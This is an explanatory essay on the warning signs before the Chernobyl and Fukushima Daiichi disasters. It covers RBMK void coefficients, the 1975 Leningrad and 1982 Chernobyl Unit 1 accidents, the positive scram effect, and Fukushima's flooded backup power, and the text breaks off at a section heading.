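# Unheeded precursor events before the Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi disasters

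## What a precursor event is, and how the two kinds of plant fail

The Chernobyl disaster began on 26 April 1986, when a power surge destroyed the fourth reactor of a nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Fukushima Daiichi disaster began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and then a tsunami cut off power and cooling at a plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and the fuel in three reactors melted. In both cases engineers already had evidence of how the plant could fail. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 and a finding at Ignalina, in Lithuania, in 1983 had exposed weaknesses in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. In Japan, *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) reports, simulations in 2008 suggested that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had seriously underestimated the danger from tsunamis.

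Engineers call such evidence a precursor, though they disagree about how much the word should cover. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a US study of several hazardous industries, counts all the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. It includes outside events such as earthquakes but treats an organisation's general culture separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a precursor to carry at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. For the history of the two disasters, the useful definition is an event or finding that shows part of the path to a severe accident without completing it. The definition includes findings because some of the most important evidence came from measurements and calculations rather than mishaps.

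A near miss is an event that caused little harm but could have caused much more under slightly different conditions. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) defines it as an almost complete sequence that one further event would have turned into an accident, which makes it a particularly severe precursor. "Warning shot" comes from writing on AI and means an incident of limited harm that shows a danger could become catastrophic, so the term does not cover a calculation on paper, although such a calculation can be a precursor.

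People also use the word "warning" for three kinds of evidence. The first is an accident at the same kind of plant, like the one at Leningrad. It proves that the failure can happen in a working reactor, but because it ended without catastrophe, the people in charge can take it as proof that the plant is safe enough. The second is a test result that exposes a flaw. It leaves less room to dispute the flaw itself, so people argue instead about whether the dangerous conditions will ever arise. This happened with the Ignalina finding, where *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually cited as INSAG-7, describes a widespread view that those conditions would never occur. INSAG-7 is the revised account of Chernobyl that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requested from its safety advisers. The third is a forecast of an outside hazard, such as a tsunami height, made before anything has gone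 wrong. How convincing it is depends on a model and on an estimate of how often the hazard strikes, and a doubter can always ask for more study.

All of these look clearer afterwards. The National Academy of Engineering committee cautioned that after an accident, people tend to think observers should have considered it highly likely, or even inevitable, beforehand.

### Reactivity, and how an RBMK runs away

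A reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, mainly uranium and plutonium. When a neutron splits an atom, the fragments carry off most of the energy and a few new neutrons fly out. Power holds steady if, on average, exactly one of those neutrons splits another atom. Reactivity measures the departure from that balance. If each fission causes an average of *k* new fissions, reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*. It is positive when the chain reaction is growing, zero when it is steady, and negative when it is dying out. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which absorb neutrons. In an emergency, the operators or an automatic system insert the rods to shut the reactor down. This is called a scram.

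How quickly positive reactivity raises a reactor's power depends on delayed neutrons. Well under one per cent of the neutrons emerge late, some of them many seconds after the fission, and physicists write this fraction as β. While reactivity stays below β, the chain reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, so people and machinery have time to respond. Above β, it grows on the immediate neutrons alone, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

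The RBMK is the Soviet reactor type used at Leningrad, Chernobyl and Ignalina. Water boils in vertical tubes that run through a stack of graphite, which acts as the moderator, slowing neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* describes the pairing of graphite moderator and water coolant as unique among power reactors. In most Western designs water is both moderator and coolant, so when too much of it turns to steam, the neutrons stay fast and the reaction weakens. In an RBMK, boiling removes water that had been absorbing neutrons, while the graphite continues to slow them.

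Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity as steam replaces water. If the coefficient is positive and large enough to outweigh the effects that damp the reaction, a rise in power causes a further rise. The extra power boils more water, and reactivity increases because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the water it replaced.

According to studies cited by the IAEA's advisers, an RBMK's void coefficient was negative with fresh fuel, at about −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per percentage point of void, but rose to between +2.0 and +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ with the well-used fuel of normal operation. At that value, turning all the water in the core to steam would raise reactivity by 4 to 5β, far beyond the range in which delayed neutrons still hold the reaction back. The design documents gave a negative coefficient for both fresh and used fuel.

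The control rods already in the core strongly affected this. The operating reactivity margin, or ORM, is the absorbing capacity of those rods, measured in standard rods; the lower limit at Chernobyl was 15. The operators thought of it as a reserve for evening out power across a core 7 metres high and 11.8 metres wide, in which distant regions behaved almost like separate reactors. They did not know that the void coefficient rose as the margin fell, or appreciate how poorly a fully raised rod worked in an emergency. It took 18 seconds to insert fully, and at first it added reactivity in the lower part of the core, a flaw known as the positive scram effect. The margin was also hard to monitor, because a computer some 50 metres from the control desk calculated it and each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes.

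On 25 April 1986 the crew of Unit 4 lowered its power to test whether a turbine could briefly keep driving cooling pumps as it spun down. The reactor spent about 11 hours at half power. The crew then reduced power further, and at 00:28 on 26 April it dropped to 30 megawatts of heat, for reasons that remain unclear. Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was now suppressing the reaction. The crew raised almost all the rods to compensate, but power recovered to only 200 megawatts. The test plan called for 700, and the ORM was below its limit, but they went ahead. All eight main pumps were driving water through the core at close to its boiling point. When the test began, shortly after 01:23, the four pumps powered by the turbine slowed and the steam in the core increased. The scram followed, and the entering rods probably added the decisive reactivity, though the IAEA's advisers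 stress that nobody is certain what started the surge. According to the World Nuclear Association, power rose to around 100 times the rated level. The space around the core could cope with steam from about two burst fuel channels, but the surge burst many more. The pressure threw off the heavy cover plate and tore open the remaining channels.

### Decay heat, and how one flood defeats every backup

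Reactor safety depends on controlling reactivity, removing heat and confining radioactive material. At Fukushima Daiichi, the chain reaction stopped when it should have. GreenFacts' *Consequences of the Fukushima nuclear accident*, a summary of the IAEA's 2015 report, records that all six units kept control of reactivity after the earthquake. But the plant lost the ability to remove heat, and confinement failed as a result.

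The heat came from the fragments of atoms that had already split. Many of these fragments are radioactive, and their decay keeps heating the fuel whatever the control rods do. *Erklärung der Nachzerfallswärme eines Kernreaktors* (2011), a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology briefing issued a week after the earthquake, estimates that Unit 1, the smallest of the three reactors that melted, was producing 92 megawatts of decay heat at the moment of shutdown, or 6.6 per cent of its full thermal power. It puts the figure at 19 megawatts by 15:30, three quarters of an hour later, 10 at eight the next morning, and almost 3 after a year. Even 19 megawatts is enough to turn at least eight kilograms of boiling water into steam every second. Once the water level drops below the top of the fuel, the fuel heats up. Above roughly 1,200 °C its zirconium alloy casing oxidises rapidly, and in steam that reaction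 gives off hydrogen. The casing melts at about 1,850 °C and the fuel somewhere above 2,400 °C.

To carry the heat away, operators need water over the fuel, pumps to move it, electricity for the pumps and instruments, and somewhere to put the heat, which engineers call the ultimate heat sink. At Fukushima, this was the Pacific. A shut-down reactor generates no electricity, so the power has to come from the grid or diesel generators. A station blackout is the loss of alternating current from both. Okamoto (2021), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, distinguishes it from the loss of all electric power, in which the batteries are lost too.

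Designers protect against such losses by installing spares, and they calculate the benefit by assuming that the spares fail independently. In a hypothetical plant where each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts, two independent generators would both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and three once in a million. But if the same flood can disable all three, the chance of losing them together is at least the chance of that flood, and a fourth generator in the same place would not lower that minimum. When one event disables several supposedly independent safety systems, it is called a common-cause failure. The National Academy of Engineering committee saw precursors as a way to detect this kind of dependence. If two failures occur together more often than a risk model predicts, the model was wrong to treat them as independent.

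The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Units 1, 2 and 3 scrammed automatically; the other three were already shut for inspection. The shaking cut all six power lines from the grid, and the diesel generators started as intended. A diagram in *Factors of the Accident*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, shows the site about 10 metres above the sea. The ministry's timeline lists a 4-metre wave at 15:27 and a 15-metre wave at 15:35. The plant's design basis, the conditions it was built to withstand, did not include a tsunami even half as high as the second wave. The water wrecked the seawater pumps, which carried heat to the ocean and also cooled most of the generators, and 11 of the 12 generators in service failed. It also flooded the switchboards, leaving almost nothing for an outside power cable to connect to. Units 1 to 5 were in station blackout, and Units 1 and 2 lost their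 batteries as well. The batteries at Unit 3 lasted about 30 hours.

TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), estimated that fuel damage began three to four hours after the earthquake at Unit 1, after 42 to 44 hours at Unit 3 and after 77 hours at Unit 2. Hydrogen explosions followed at Units 1, 3 and 4. The hydrogen had probably reached Unit 4 through shared pipes, according to TEPCO's *Accident Review*. For almost three hours after the flood, the operators of Unit 1 had no working instruments to show that its emergency cooling had stopped. Acton and Hibbs conclude from this that it would be unfair to blame the operators much for what they did after the wave, and that the real opportunity to prevent the accident came in the years before it. This argument applies even more strongly to Chernobyl, where the final power surge left the operators no time to act.

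### What the INES scale measures

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is the usual measure of how serious a nuclear event was. Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency devised it in 1990. Level 0 events have no safety significance, Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below it. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at Level 7, according to Planète Énergies' *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which badly damaged a core but released little radiation, is at Level 5.

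INES ratings depend mostly on what happened and only to a limited extent on what nearly happened. Under the rules in the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), officials assess harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material, and loss of defence in depth, meaning the successive layers of protection against an accident. The highest of the three results becomes the rating. An event that removed layers of protection without causing harm is therefore still rated, and officials can add a level for common-cause failure, bad procedures or poor safety culture. But without actual consequences, the rating cannot exceed Level 3. This limit is the same whether the event nearly became a Level 5 or a Level 7 accident, although a Level 7 accident is about a hundred times more severe on the scale.

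The IAEA presents INES as a tool for telling the press and the public how significant an event was, and advises against using it to compare the safety of plants or countries. INES did not yet exist when the events at Leningrad and Ignalina occurred.

### Four questions to ask of a warning

To judge whether people failed to heed a warning, one has to ask what it showed, who learned of it, and what anyone changed as a result, as distinct from what they promised or recommended. The Leningrad accident and the Ignalina finding exposed different parts of the path to Chernobyl, and neither exposed all of it. The IAEA's advisers found that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, so the staff could not have ignored these.

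The last and usually hardest question is whether the missing change would have prevented the disaster. The IAEA's advisers thought that a failed pump or a ruptured fuel channel could have set off an almost identical accident at Chernobyl, so better control rods alone might not have saved Unit 4 in the state it had reached that night. The question is easier to answer for Fukushima. Acton and Hibbs argue that TEPCO could have averted a major accident, even with the site flooded, by moving the generators and batteries uphill or into watertight bunkers, sealing their connections to the safety systems, and either protecting the seawater pumps or building another way to remove the heat.

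## 1975 to 1982: fuel damage at Leningrad and at Chernobyl Unit 1

Leningrad Unit 1 started up in 1973 on the Gulf of Finland, about 70 kilometres from the city centre. It was the first RBMK-1000, the model later built at Chernobyl, and Soviet planners treated it as a test bed as well as a power station. In 1972 the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov, scientific head of the project, told its builders that the state needed experience with this unit to check the design calculations for a whole series of plants.

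Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct how the unit's fuel was damaged two years after the unit started up. They rely mostly on memoirs because the official investigators' findings are still unpublished. Their main witness is Viktor Abakumov, a reactor control engineer on shift that night, who blames his senior colleague Mikhail Karrask. Karrask published a defence. The order of events is therefore more certain than who was at fault.

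### Restarting a poisoned core

On the night of 29 to 30 November 1975 the operators were taking one of the unit's two turbines out of service for repair. They reduced its load to zero and the reactor to half power. The turbine engineer was then supposed to disconnect the idle generator from the grid but disconnected the other one, which was still carrying the load. The turbine's protection system tripped, and the reactor scrammed.

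The deputy shift head ordered the crew to get the generator back on line as fast as possible. The plant had output targets to meet, and restarts that broke the operating rules were common there. Karrask succeeded on the second attempt. By then xenon was absorbing so many neutrons that he had to withdraw almost all the manually controlled rods to get a chain reaction, and the ORM had fallen below eight rods.

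Even so, the reaction started only in one part of the core, around fuel channel 13-33, while the xenon still suppressed it elsewhere. A protection system designed to detect lopsided power blocked any further increase. According to Abakumov, Karrask bypassed it by adjusting the signals from detectors at the side of the core. Three members of the investigating commission, all from NIKIET, the institute that designed the reactor, later described the same manipulation without naming anyone.

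As the crew raised power, the fuel around channel 13-33 produced most of it. The fuel's metal casings failed and the channel's tube burst. When an alarm registered moisture in the graphite, Karrask pressed the emergency button and the reactor shut down. Contaminated cooling water had already carried fragments of fuel into the graphite. Staff later had to unload nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods that sit in the channels.

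Wikipedia's *Partial meltdown of Leningrad unit 1 and Chernobyl unit 1*, an unreviewed draft, puts the reactor at 800 megawatts of heat by this stage, almost 600 of them gained in 20 minutes. The draft is weak evidence, but its figures help to explain how fuel could burn in a reactor at a quarter of its rated power. Chernobyl Unit 4, a reactor of the same type, had 1,660 fuel channels, and its designers allowed no more than 3 megawatts in each. The average channel produced 1.9 megawatts at the full power of 3,200 megawatts. At 800 megawatts the average would be just under 0.5 megawatts, so a channel would have to run at more than six times the average to exceed its limit. Such a large difference was possible because an RBMK restarted in this way heated very unevenly.

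### Why the power gathered in one place

Xenon-135 comes mostly from another fission product, iodine-135, which decays into it with a half-life of about 6.6 hours. It disappears in two ways. It decays, with a half-life of about 9.1 hours, or it captures a neutron and turns into a form of xenon that absorbs very few. Let *I* and *X* be the amounts of iodine and xenon in some part of the core, and *F* the intensity of the neutrons there. Leaving out the little xenon that fission makes directly, the amount of xenon changes at the rate

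*aI* − *bX* − *cFX*

where *a* and *b* are the two decay rates and *c* measures how readily xenon captures neutrons. At high power the last term removes most of the xenon. A scram cuts *F* almost to zero, so that removal stops at once, while the iodine already in the fuel continues to decay. The xenon therefore builds up for several hours before it dies away. This is xenon poisoning. The operators can wait for a day or two until it passes, or they can withdraw control rods to make up for the neutrons it absorbs.

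By 1984 the operating rules for Chernobyl Units 3 and 4 required a large ORM for a quick restart. A Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg quotes the rules in its 1991 report, which the IAEA published with INSAG-7. After a short shutdown, the required ORM was 30 rods if the reactor had been running below half power, 45 if it had been running at 50 to 80 per cent, and 50 above that. If the ORM fell to 15 rods during the restart and kept falling, the operators had to drop all the rods back into the core, whereas the Leningrad crew had continued with fewer than eight.

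Xenon also magnifies differences between parts of a core. Where *F* is higher, xenon burns away faster and *F* rises further, while xenon accumulates where *F* is lower. In a small reactor, neutrons spreading from the side with higher *F* to the side with lower *F* even this out. An RBMK core is too wide for that, because a neutron usually travels well under a metre before something absorbs it. The Shteynberg commission cites calculations that a layer of the core between 0.7 and 2 metres deep, depending on its condition, could sustain a chain reaction by itself.

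Engineers at Leningrad had seen signs of this before the accident. V. Fedulenko, a physicist from the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy who served on the investigating commission, recalled experiments near full power in which xenon made the power shift from the top of the core to the bottom and back every 23 to 25 hours.

### The date and the release

The date of 30 November is firm, since both the Shteynberg commission and people who worked at the plant give it. Of the accounts considered here, only Wikipedia's draft gives 28 November, and it does not explain the difference.

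The size of the release is much less certain. Estimates run from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, a curie being 37 billion radioactive decays per second. Yusov and colleagues call the figures disputed, take the whole range from an earlier researcher, A. Starostin, and cite no measurement for either end. The often repeated figure of 1.5 million is the top of this elevenfold range, and no published data supports it. A total in curies is also a poor measure of harm, because it counts a gas that decays within hours the same as caesium that stays in the soil for decades.

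Accounts also conflict on whether people living nearby were warned. Digges (2009), writing for the environmental group Bellona, reports that radio and television told residents in and around Leningrad to stay indoors. Abakumov says that the plant released the radioactivity without notifying the population. These accounts include no recording or text of the broadcasts, and Digges adds that the details of the accident remain classified.

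### A defective tube or a defective design

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Leningrad plant and the Soviet weapons programme, investigated the accident itself. Its commission attributed the burst to a manufacturing defect in the channel. Such a defect could explain the burst, but not the fuel leaks in dozens of neighbouring channels. It also does not explain why the authorities reprimanded the shift, the plant's director and chief engineer, and the heads of the design institutes.

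Within months, experts in the same ministry were discussing a problem in the reactor itself. A resolution of 5–6 May 1976 set up a commission to refine the safety provisions for the RBMK. According to the Shteynberg commission, the resolution listed unsolved problems in cooling the fuel and channels if the normal water supply failed. One was the reactivity added as water turned to steam. To be safe, the reactor needed an emergency system that could stop the chain reaction fast enough to outweigh that effect. The resolution also recorded that the Kurchatov Institute wanted the designers to develop an additional, faster shutdown system.

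The new commission asked for less. It recommended that NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute review the institute's calculations, run further calculations to test whether the existing emergency system was adequate, and then propose what to do. It also wanted faster work on what happens when the amount of steam in the core rises sharply. Fifteen years later, the Shteynberg commission found that these recommendations had still not been carried out.

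The resolution shows that by May 1976 senior specialists had put in writing two of the weaknesses behind the 1986 disaster, the reactivity added by steam and the slowness of the scram. Shteynberg and his colleagues also took it as proof that these specialists knew the reactor's design had caused the Leningrad accident, which goes somewhat further than the document does. The resolution dealt mainly with broken pipes and lost coolant, and a person who sincerely believed that a defective tube had caused the accident could also have asked what would happen if a larger pipe broke. The ministry kept the findings on Leningrad from the separate ministry that was about to run Chernobyl.

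### The void coefficient, measured and assumed

The specialists had measurements to go on. Engineers had been measuring the void coefficient since Leningrad Unit 1 started up in 1973, and they watched it climb. A fresh RBMK core contained a couple of hundred additional absorbers, fixed in fuel channels to soak up the surplus reactivity of new fuel. As the fuel burned, the staff took them out. The Shteynberg commission gives these values for fuel with 1.8 per cent uranium-235:

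| Reactor | Early, with most of the absorbers in place | Later, with few left |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad Unit 1 | −0.22β (211 absorbers) | +5.1β (32 absorbers) |
| Chernobyl Unit 1 | −0.16β (215 absorbers) | +4.9β (39 absorbers) |
| Chernobyl Unit 2 | −0.38β (179 absorbers) | +5.3β (40 absorbers) |

The values give the change in reactivity if all the water in the core turned to steam, in units of β, the fraction of neutrons that emerge late. If the effect is roughly proportional, then at +5β, boiling away a fifth of the water would add 1β.

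The engineers also measured how long it took for power to rise on one side of the core and fall on the other. As the coefficient approached +5β, that time fell to about three minutes, and the reactor became hard to control.

The designers' safety case relied on their calculation of the worst accident they considered, a break in a main coolant pipe. In that calculation, reactivity rose to +2β as the water became less dense, then fell below zero, so the reactor would shut itself down. The designers therefore saw no need to study how to stop the reactor after a leak. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 instead gave a rise to +5β and a runaway increase in power. According to the Shteynberg commission, none of the designers, the plants or the regulator gave the measured values proper weight or tried to explain why they differed from the design.

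One reason may be that the reactor behaved acceptably in normal operation. As fuel gets hotter, it captures more neutrons without splitting, and at high power this damping outweighed the effect of steam. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer in 1986, explained in Nuclear Engineering International that the balance changed at low power, where the same increase in heat produced many times more steam by volume. The plant's staff measured the combined effect only near full power, where it was negative. All the data the Shteynberg commission found were for more than half power. Both the Leningrad accident and the Chernobyl disaster happened below half power.

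### What changed after 1975

On 1 December 1975, the day after the Leningrad accident, the Soviet Council of Ministers approved the technical design of Chernobyl Units 3 and 4, too soon for any findings from the accident to influence the decision. The designers made changes in the following years, and some of them addressed the right problem.

In 1976 the designers decided to raise the fuel's uranium-235 content from 1.8 to 2 per cent, to make the reactor more stable, and to install local automatic control, in which detectors inside the core adjust the power region by region. The newer units, including Chernobyl 3 and 4, had 211 control rods instead of 179. The higher enrichment and additional rods largely restored a draft design of 1965, which had specified 2 per cent fuel and 212 rods. The designers had cut both before building Leningrad. They did not restore the draft's 7-metre absorbers,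 which were long enough to cover the full height of the core. Most of the rods in the finished reactors had 5-metre absorbers.

Once the richer fuel had burned long enough, the void coefficient again approached +5β, even with an ORM of 26 to 30 rods. The fuel in Chernobyl Unit 4 had reached a similar age by April 1986. Local automatic control worked only above 10 per cent of full power, or 320 megawatts. Below that, the operators had to rely on detectors outside the core, all mounted level with its middle, which showed neither what was happening in the centre nor how power was divided between top and bottom. A restart like the one at Leningrad had to pass through this range, and Unit 4 was in it, at 200 megawatts, when its last test began.

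New operating rules also required the chief engineer's permission to run with an ORM below 26 rods, and required operators to shut the reactor down at 15. Dyatlov says both limits were introduced after the Leningrad accident, and Yusov and colleagues say the same of the lower one. The Shteynberg commission describes the 1975 crew's margin as well below 15 rods, but that limit did not yet exist, so the rule they were breaking was an earlier, looser one.

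According to Dyatlov, plant staff saw these limits only as an aid to evening out power. He went to prison for his part in the disaster and had a strong motive to say this, but the Shteynberg commission read the rules the same way and found nothing in them to suggest that a low margin could disable the emergency system. The designers also treated the minimum as flexible. In 1983, NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute approved a safety report for a planned extension of Chernobyl. The report let the chief engineer authorise up to three days of operation below the normal minimum and forbade operation only below 10 rods. The designers also did not connect the ORM to an alarm or an automatic shutdown.

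Engineers did not install the faster shutdown system, which could insert its rods in about 2.5 seconds instead of 18, until after 1986. The chief design engineer had proposed a cheaper remedy on 22 February 1977. An RBMK has a couple of dozen shortened rods that enter from below, which operators use to balance the power between the top and bottom of the core. Under the proposal, a scram would also drive these rods in, so that some absorber would reach the bottom immediately. Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl Unit 4, never received this change.

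According to the Shteynberg commission, the 1977 proposal was meant to offset the positive scram effect, which engineers measured only in 1983. If that was the reason given at the time, the designers knew of the flaw at least six years before the tests usually credited with finding it. But the commission does not quote the proposal's reasoning, so in 1991 it may have been describing what the change would have achieved rather than its original purpose.

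### The designers' study of 1980

NIKIET's own engineers described the reactor's weaknesses in a 1980 report on how reactivity changed during transients at Chernobyl. Several of the conditions it described were present in Unit 4 on the night of the disaster six years later. A lower ORM made almost all the reactivity coefficients more positive, and that night the ORM was below its limit. Longer-burned fuel had the same effect, and three quarters of the assemblies in Unit 4 dated from its first loading. More water flowing through a channel made the reactor less stable, and all eight main pumps were running. The report also found that at low power the peak could exceed ten times the average, far more than the sixfold concentration that would have overloaded a channel at Leningrad. A rod near such a peak could have tens of times the effect of a rod far from it, so the number of rods alone was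 a poor guide to safety.

The Shteynberg commission concluded from this study that the designers were well aware of the dangers but had never calculated how bad the consequences could be. Both could be true because the study listed effects one at a time. Calculating their combined effect required a three-dimensional model of neutrons, heat and flowing water that could follow rapid changes, and Soviet institutes had no such model until shortly before the disaster. Even without one, the designers could have seen that the list described a reactor at low power with few rods in it, and could have forbidden that condition until somebody had studied it. They set no minimum power for the RBMK before 1986, although they used the study in the safety analysis for Chernobyl's planned extension.

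### Chernobyl Unit 1, September 1982

The second accident happened at Chernobyl Unit 1 in 1982. INSAG-7 confirms that fuel failed there and names the event alongside Leningrad as a sign of major weaknesses in the RBMK, but it gives no details. The fullest description used here is an unreviewed Wikipedia draft, so the details are tentative. It dates the accident to 9 September. A valve that supplied cooling water to one channel had stayed closed after maintenance, and when the reactor restarted, the uranium in that channel overheated and the tube ruptured. The staff took several hours to notice, and in the meantime particles of uranium oxide and other radioactive material escaped through the ventilation stack. Nobody died, and the unit returned to service after eight months. According to the draft, its output was permanently cut from 1,000 to 800 megawatts of electricity.

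The draft reports two explanations: the operators were to blame for the closed valve, or the channels, which the plant had made on site, were substandard. These are much the same alternatives as at Leningrad, staff error or a bad tube, and neither would require changing the reactor.

In both accidents, a restart ended with a burst channel and a release through the stack. The fuel at Leningrad failed because too much of the core's power was concentrated around it. But if the valve was the cause at Chernobyl, the fuel there failed because it had lost its water, which can happen in any reactor that cools its fuel in separate tubes. The draft's account of the 1982 accident includes no xenon, low ORM or power surge, so that accident revealed much less about how the 1986 disaster could happen, even if, as the draft claims, it did more damage than the one at Leningrad.

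The IAEA's advisers later reasoned that a ruptured channel could start a runaway reaction in an RBMK that was already in a bad enough state, because the escaping water flashes to steam and adds reactivity nearby. By 1982, channels had ruptured twice in seven years without causing a runaway. This showed only that the reactor could tolerate one burst tube under the conditions on those two days, but an engineer could have taken it as evidence that the reactor tolerated such failures in general.

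### How much of the path was visible

The Leningrad accident resembled the 1986 disaster far more than the Chernobyl Unit 1 accident did. In both 1975 and 1986, a crew under pressure to finish a job tried to raise the power of a xenon-poisoned reactor, withdrew nearly all the rods to do it, and ended up with a core whose regions ran almost independently. An investigator with the facts of 1975 and the measured void coefficients could have concluded that this condition was dangerous and that rules alone would not prevent it, since the Leningrad crew had broken existing rules. The IAEA's advisers describe the Leningrad accident more cautiously, as showing "in retrospect" that local reactivity feedback could damage an RBMK, and they found no sign that anybody had analysed it thoroughly.

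The two men who were at the controls disagree about how close Leningrad came to a catastrophe. Karrask believed that the crew had saved the country from a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and deserved medals instead of reprimands. Abakumov replied that the state of the core ruled out such a disaster, because the reactivity added by the entering rods could not have produced enough steam to set off a runaway. Neither account includes a calculation, though Abakumov's is more specific.

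Nothing in the accident on the night of 30 November suggested that the scram itself could be dangerous. Karrask had pressed the emergency button with most of the rods out of the core, much as the operators of Unit 4 would in 1986, and the reactor had stopped, so anyone who studied the accident closely would have become more confident in the scram.

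## 1983 to 1986: the finding that emergency shutdown could raise reactor power

In November and December 1983, engineers starting up two new reactors, Ignalina Unit 1 and Chernobyl Unit 4, found that emergency shutdown, or scram, was less dependable than it had seemed in the Leningrad accident. When they lowered certain control rods from the fully raised position, reactivity rose before it fell. By early February 1984, the reactors' designers had written to the plants about this positive scram effect and listed several ways to remove it. Almost all the rods in Chernobyl Unit 4 still had the flaw in April 1986.

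### Why a shutdown rod could add reactivity

Most of an RBMK's control rods enter the core from above, each in its own channel of water. If water filled the space left by a raised rod, it would absorb some of the neutrons the rod had been absorbing, and moving the rod would change reactivity less. The designers therefore hung a graphite rod, called a displacer, beneath the absorbing section of each control rod to keep the water out, because graphite absorbs very few neutrons.

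The core was 7 metres high and the displacer was 4.5 metres long. A telescopic link joined the displacer to the absorber, with 1.25 metres of water between them. According to the IAEA's advisers, when a rod was fully raised, its displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

When such a rod started down, the absorber replaced water at the top of the core, which reduced reactivity, while graphite replaced water at the bottom, which increased it. The net effect depended on how the neutrons were distributed. In the simplest theory, the effect of a change in absorption grows with the square of the neutron intensity at that spot. If the intensity near the bottom is three times that near the top, a given change has nine times the effect at the bottom. Removing a weak absorber such as water from the bottom could then outweigh adding a strong one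 at the top.

The rods' slowness made this worse. They fitted their channels so closely that the water damped their fall, and they moved at 0.4 metres per second, so full insertion took 18 seconds. A rod needed about three seconds to push out the water at the bottom, and by then its absorber had reached only 1.25 metres into the core.

Because a shallow layer of the core could sustain a chain reaction by itself, graphite entering many channels at once could start a power surge at the bottom while the absorbers were still suppressing the reaction at the top.

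### What the engineers measured

During the startup of a new reactor, engineers lower rods individually or in small groups to measure how much reactivity they control. The results from Ignalina are recorded in a letter published in English translation by the website Forgotten Chernobyl. A single manually operated rod added up to 0.01β of reactivity within its first 1.5 metres of travel. Four automatic-control rods added 0.03β over 2.5 metres. Their links were shorter, so all the water in their channels lay below the displacer. The 24 rods reserved for emergencies also added 0.03β at first.

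These are small amounts, since a chain reaction can sustain itself without delayed neutrons only at 1β. But a scram moves nearly all the rods together. If 150 fully raised rods each added 0.01β, the total would be 1.5β. If each added only as much as the average emergency rod did, the total would be about 0.2β. These totals are only illustrative, because rods affect one another and a new core lacks the strongly positive void coefficient of a used one. Still, they show that measurements on a few rods could not establish whether a full scram was safe.

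According to the same letter, engineers had seen slightly smaller increases at Chernobyl Units 3 and 4 before the effect appeared at Ignalina. Unit 3 was already running in 1982, so if its engineers took their measurements at startup, they saw the effect at least a year before the engineers at Ignalina. The letter calls it "a known phenomenon". This makes it somewhat more likely that the chief design engineer was thinking of the same flaw in 1977, when he proposed driving the shortened rods in from below during a scram.

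Chernobyl Unit 4 went into service with the flawed rods in December 1983, within weeks of the measurements. Its crew had not completed the turbine test by then and were still trying to in April 1986.

### The Kurchatov Institute's warning

The first written warning came from the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, on 23 December 1983. Its specialists described what happens when a plant disconnects one of a reactor's two turbines, which is an ordinary event. The reactor drops to half power, xenon builds up, and the ORM shrinks as operators raise rods to compensate. The power also becomes uneven from top to bottom, peaking at up to 1.9 times the average, compared with a design figure of 1.4. The specialists wrote that a scram in this state might add reactivity, and they thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations".

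They wanted new rods without the lower column of water, and an accident study based on the rods' measured behaviour instead of the design assumptions. Until both were complete, they wanted the operating rules to limit how many rods could be fully raised. The Shteynberg commission judged in 1991 that these steps might have prevented the disaster.

Much of the institute's example happened at Chernobyl on 25 April 1986, the day before the explosion. Unit 4 was at about half power that morning when its computer calculated an ORM of 13.2 rods, below the limit of 15. The calculation left out 12 automatic rods, so the true margin was probably higher. The plant disconnected one turbine at 13:05. The margin recovered by the evening as the xenon decayed. Even so, the unit had spent hours close to a state that specialists had warned 28 months earlier could make a scram harmful.

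### The notice to the plants

The second warning is the letter of 2 February 1984, which contains the Ignalina measurements. It is on the letterhead of the reactor's designers, NIKIET, and NIKIET's deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, signed it, although Forgotten Chernobyl introduces it as the work of Ignalina's operators. The Shteynberg commission cites a NIKIET letter with the same date and proposals as the chief designer's notice to all RBMK plants. The two letters are almost certainly the same document, although their reference numbers differ slightly.

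The letter's mailing list includes the Kurchatov Institute and the directors of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl plants. The director at Chernobyl was V. P. Brukhanov. Three other addressees are listed only by post-box numbers, which Soviet organisations used to conceal their identity. One of these was in the Leningrad region and may have been the Leningrad plant. A handwritten note contains an order to send the letter to everyone on the list.

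This conflicts with the account in Nuclear Engineering International, in which nobody told "the operating community" about the flaw. The most likely explanation is that the notice stopped with managers. The Shteynberg commission confirmed that NIKIET informed the plants, but also found that operators had received no explanation and did not know before the accident that a low ORM could disable the scram. None of these accounts records whether the letter reached Brukhanov or what he did with it.

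Even a manager who read the letter closely might not have been alarmed. Cherkashov described a known effect on which decisions had already been made, and the proposals ranged from cutting pieces off a few rods to shortening the whole core. The letter contained no instruction for plants to change their operations immediately, and the engineers had not calculated what the effect could do to a reactor at power.

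### The belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise

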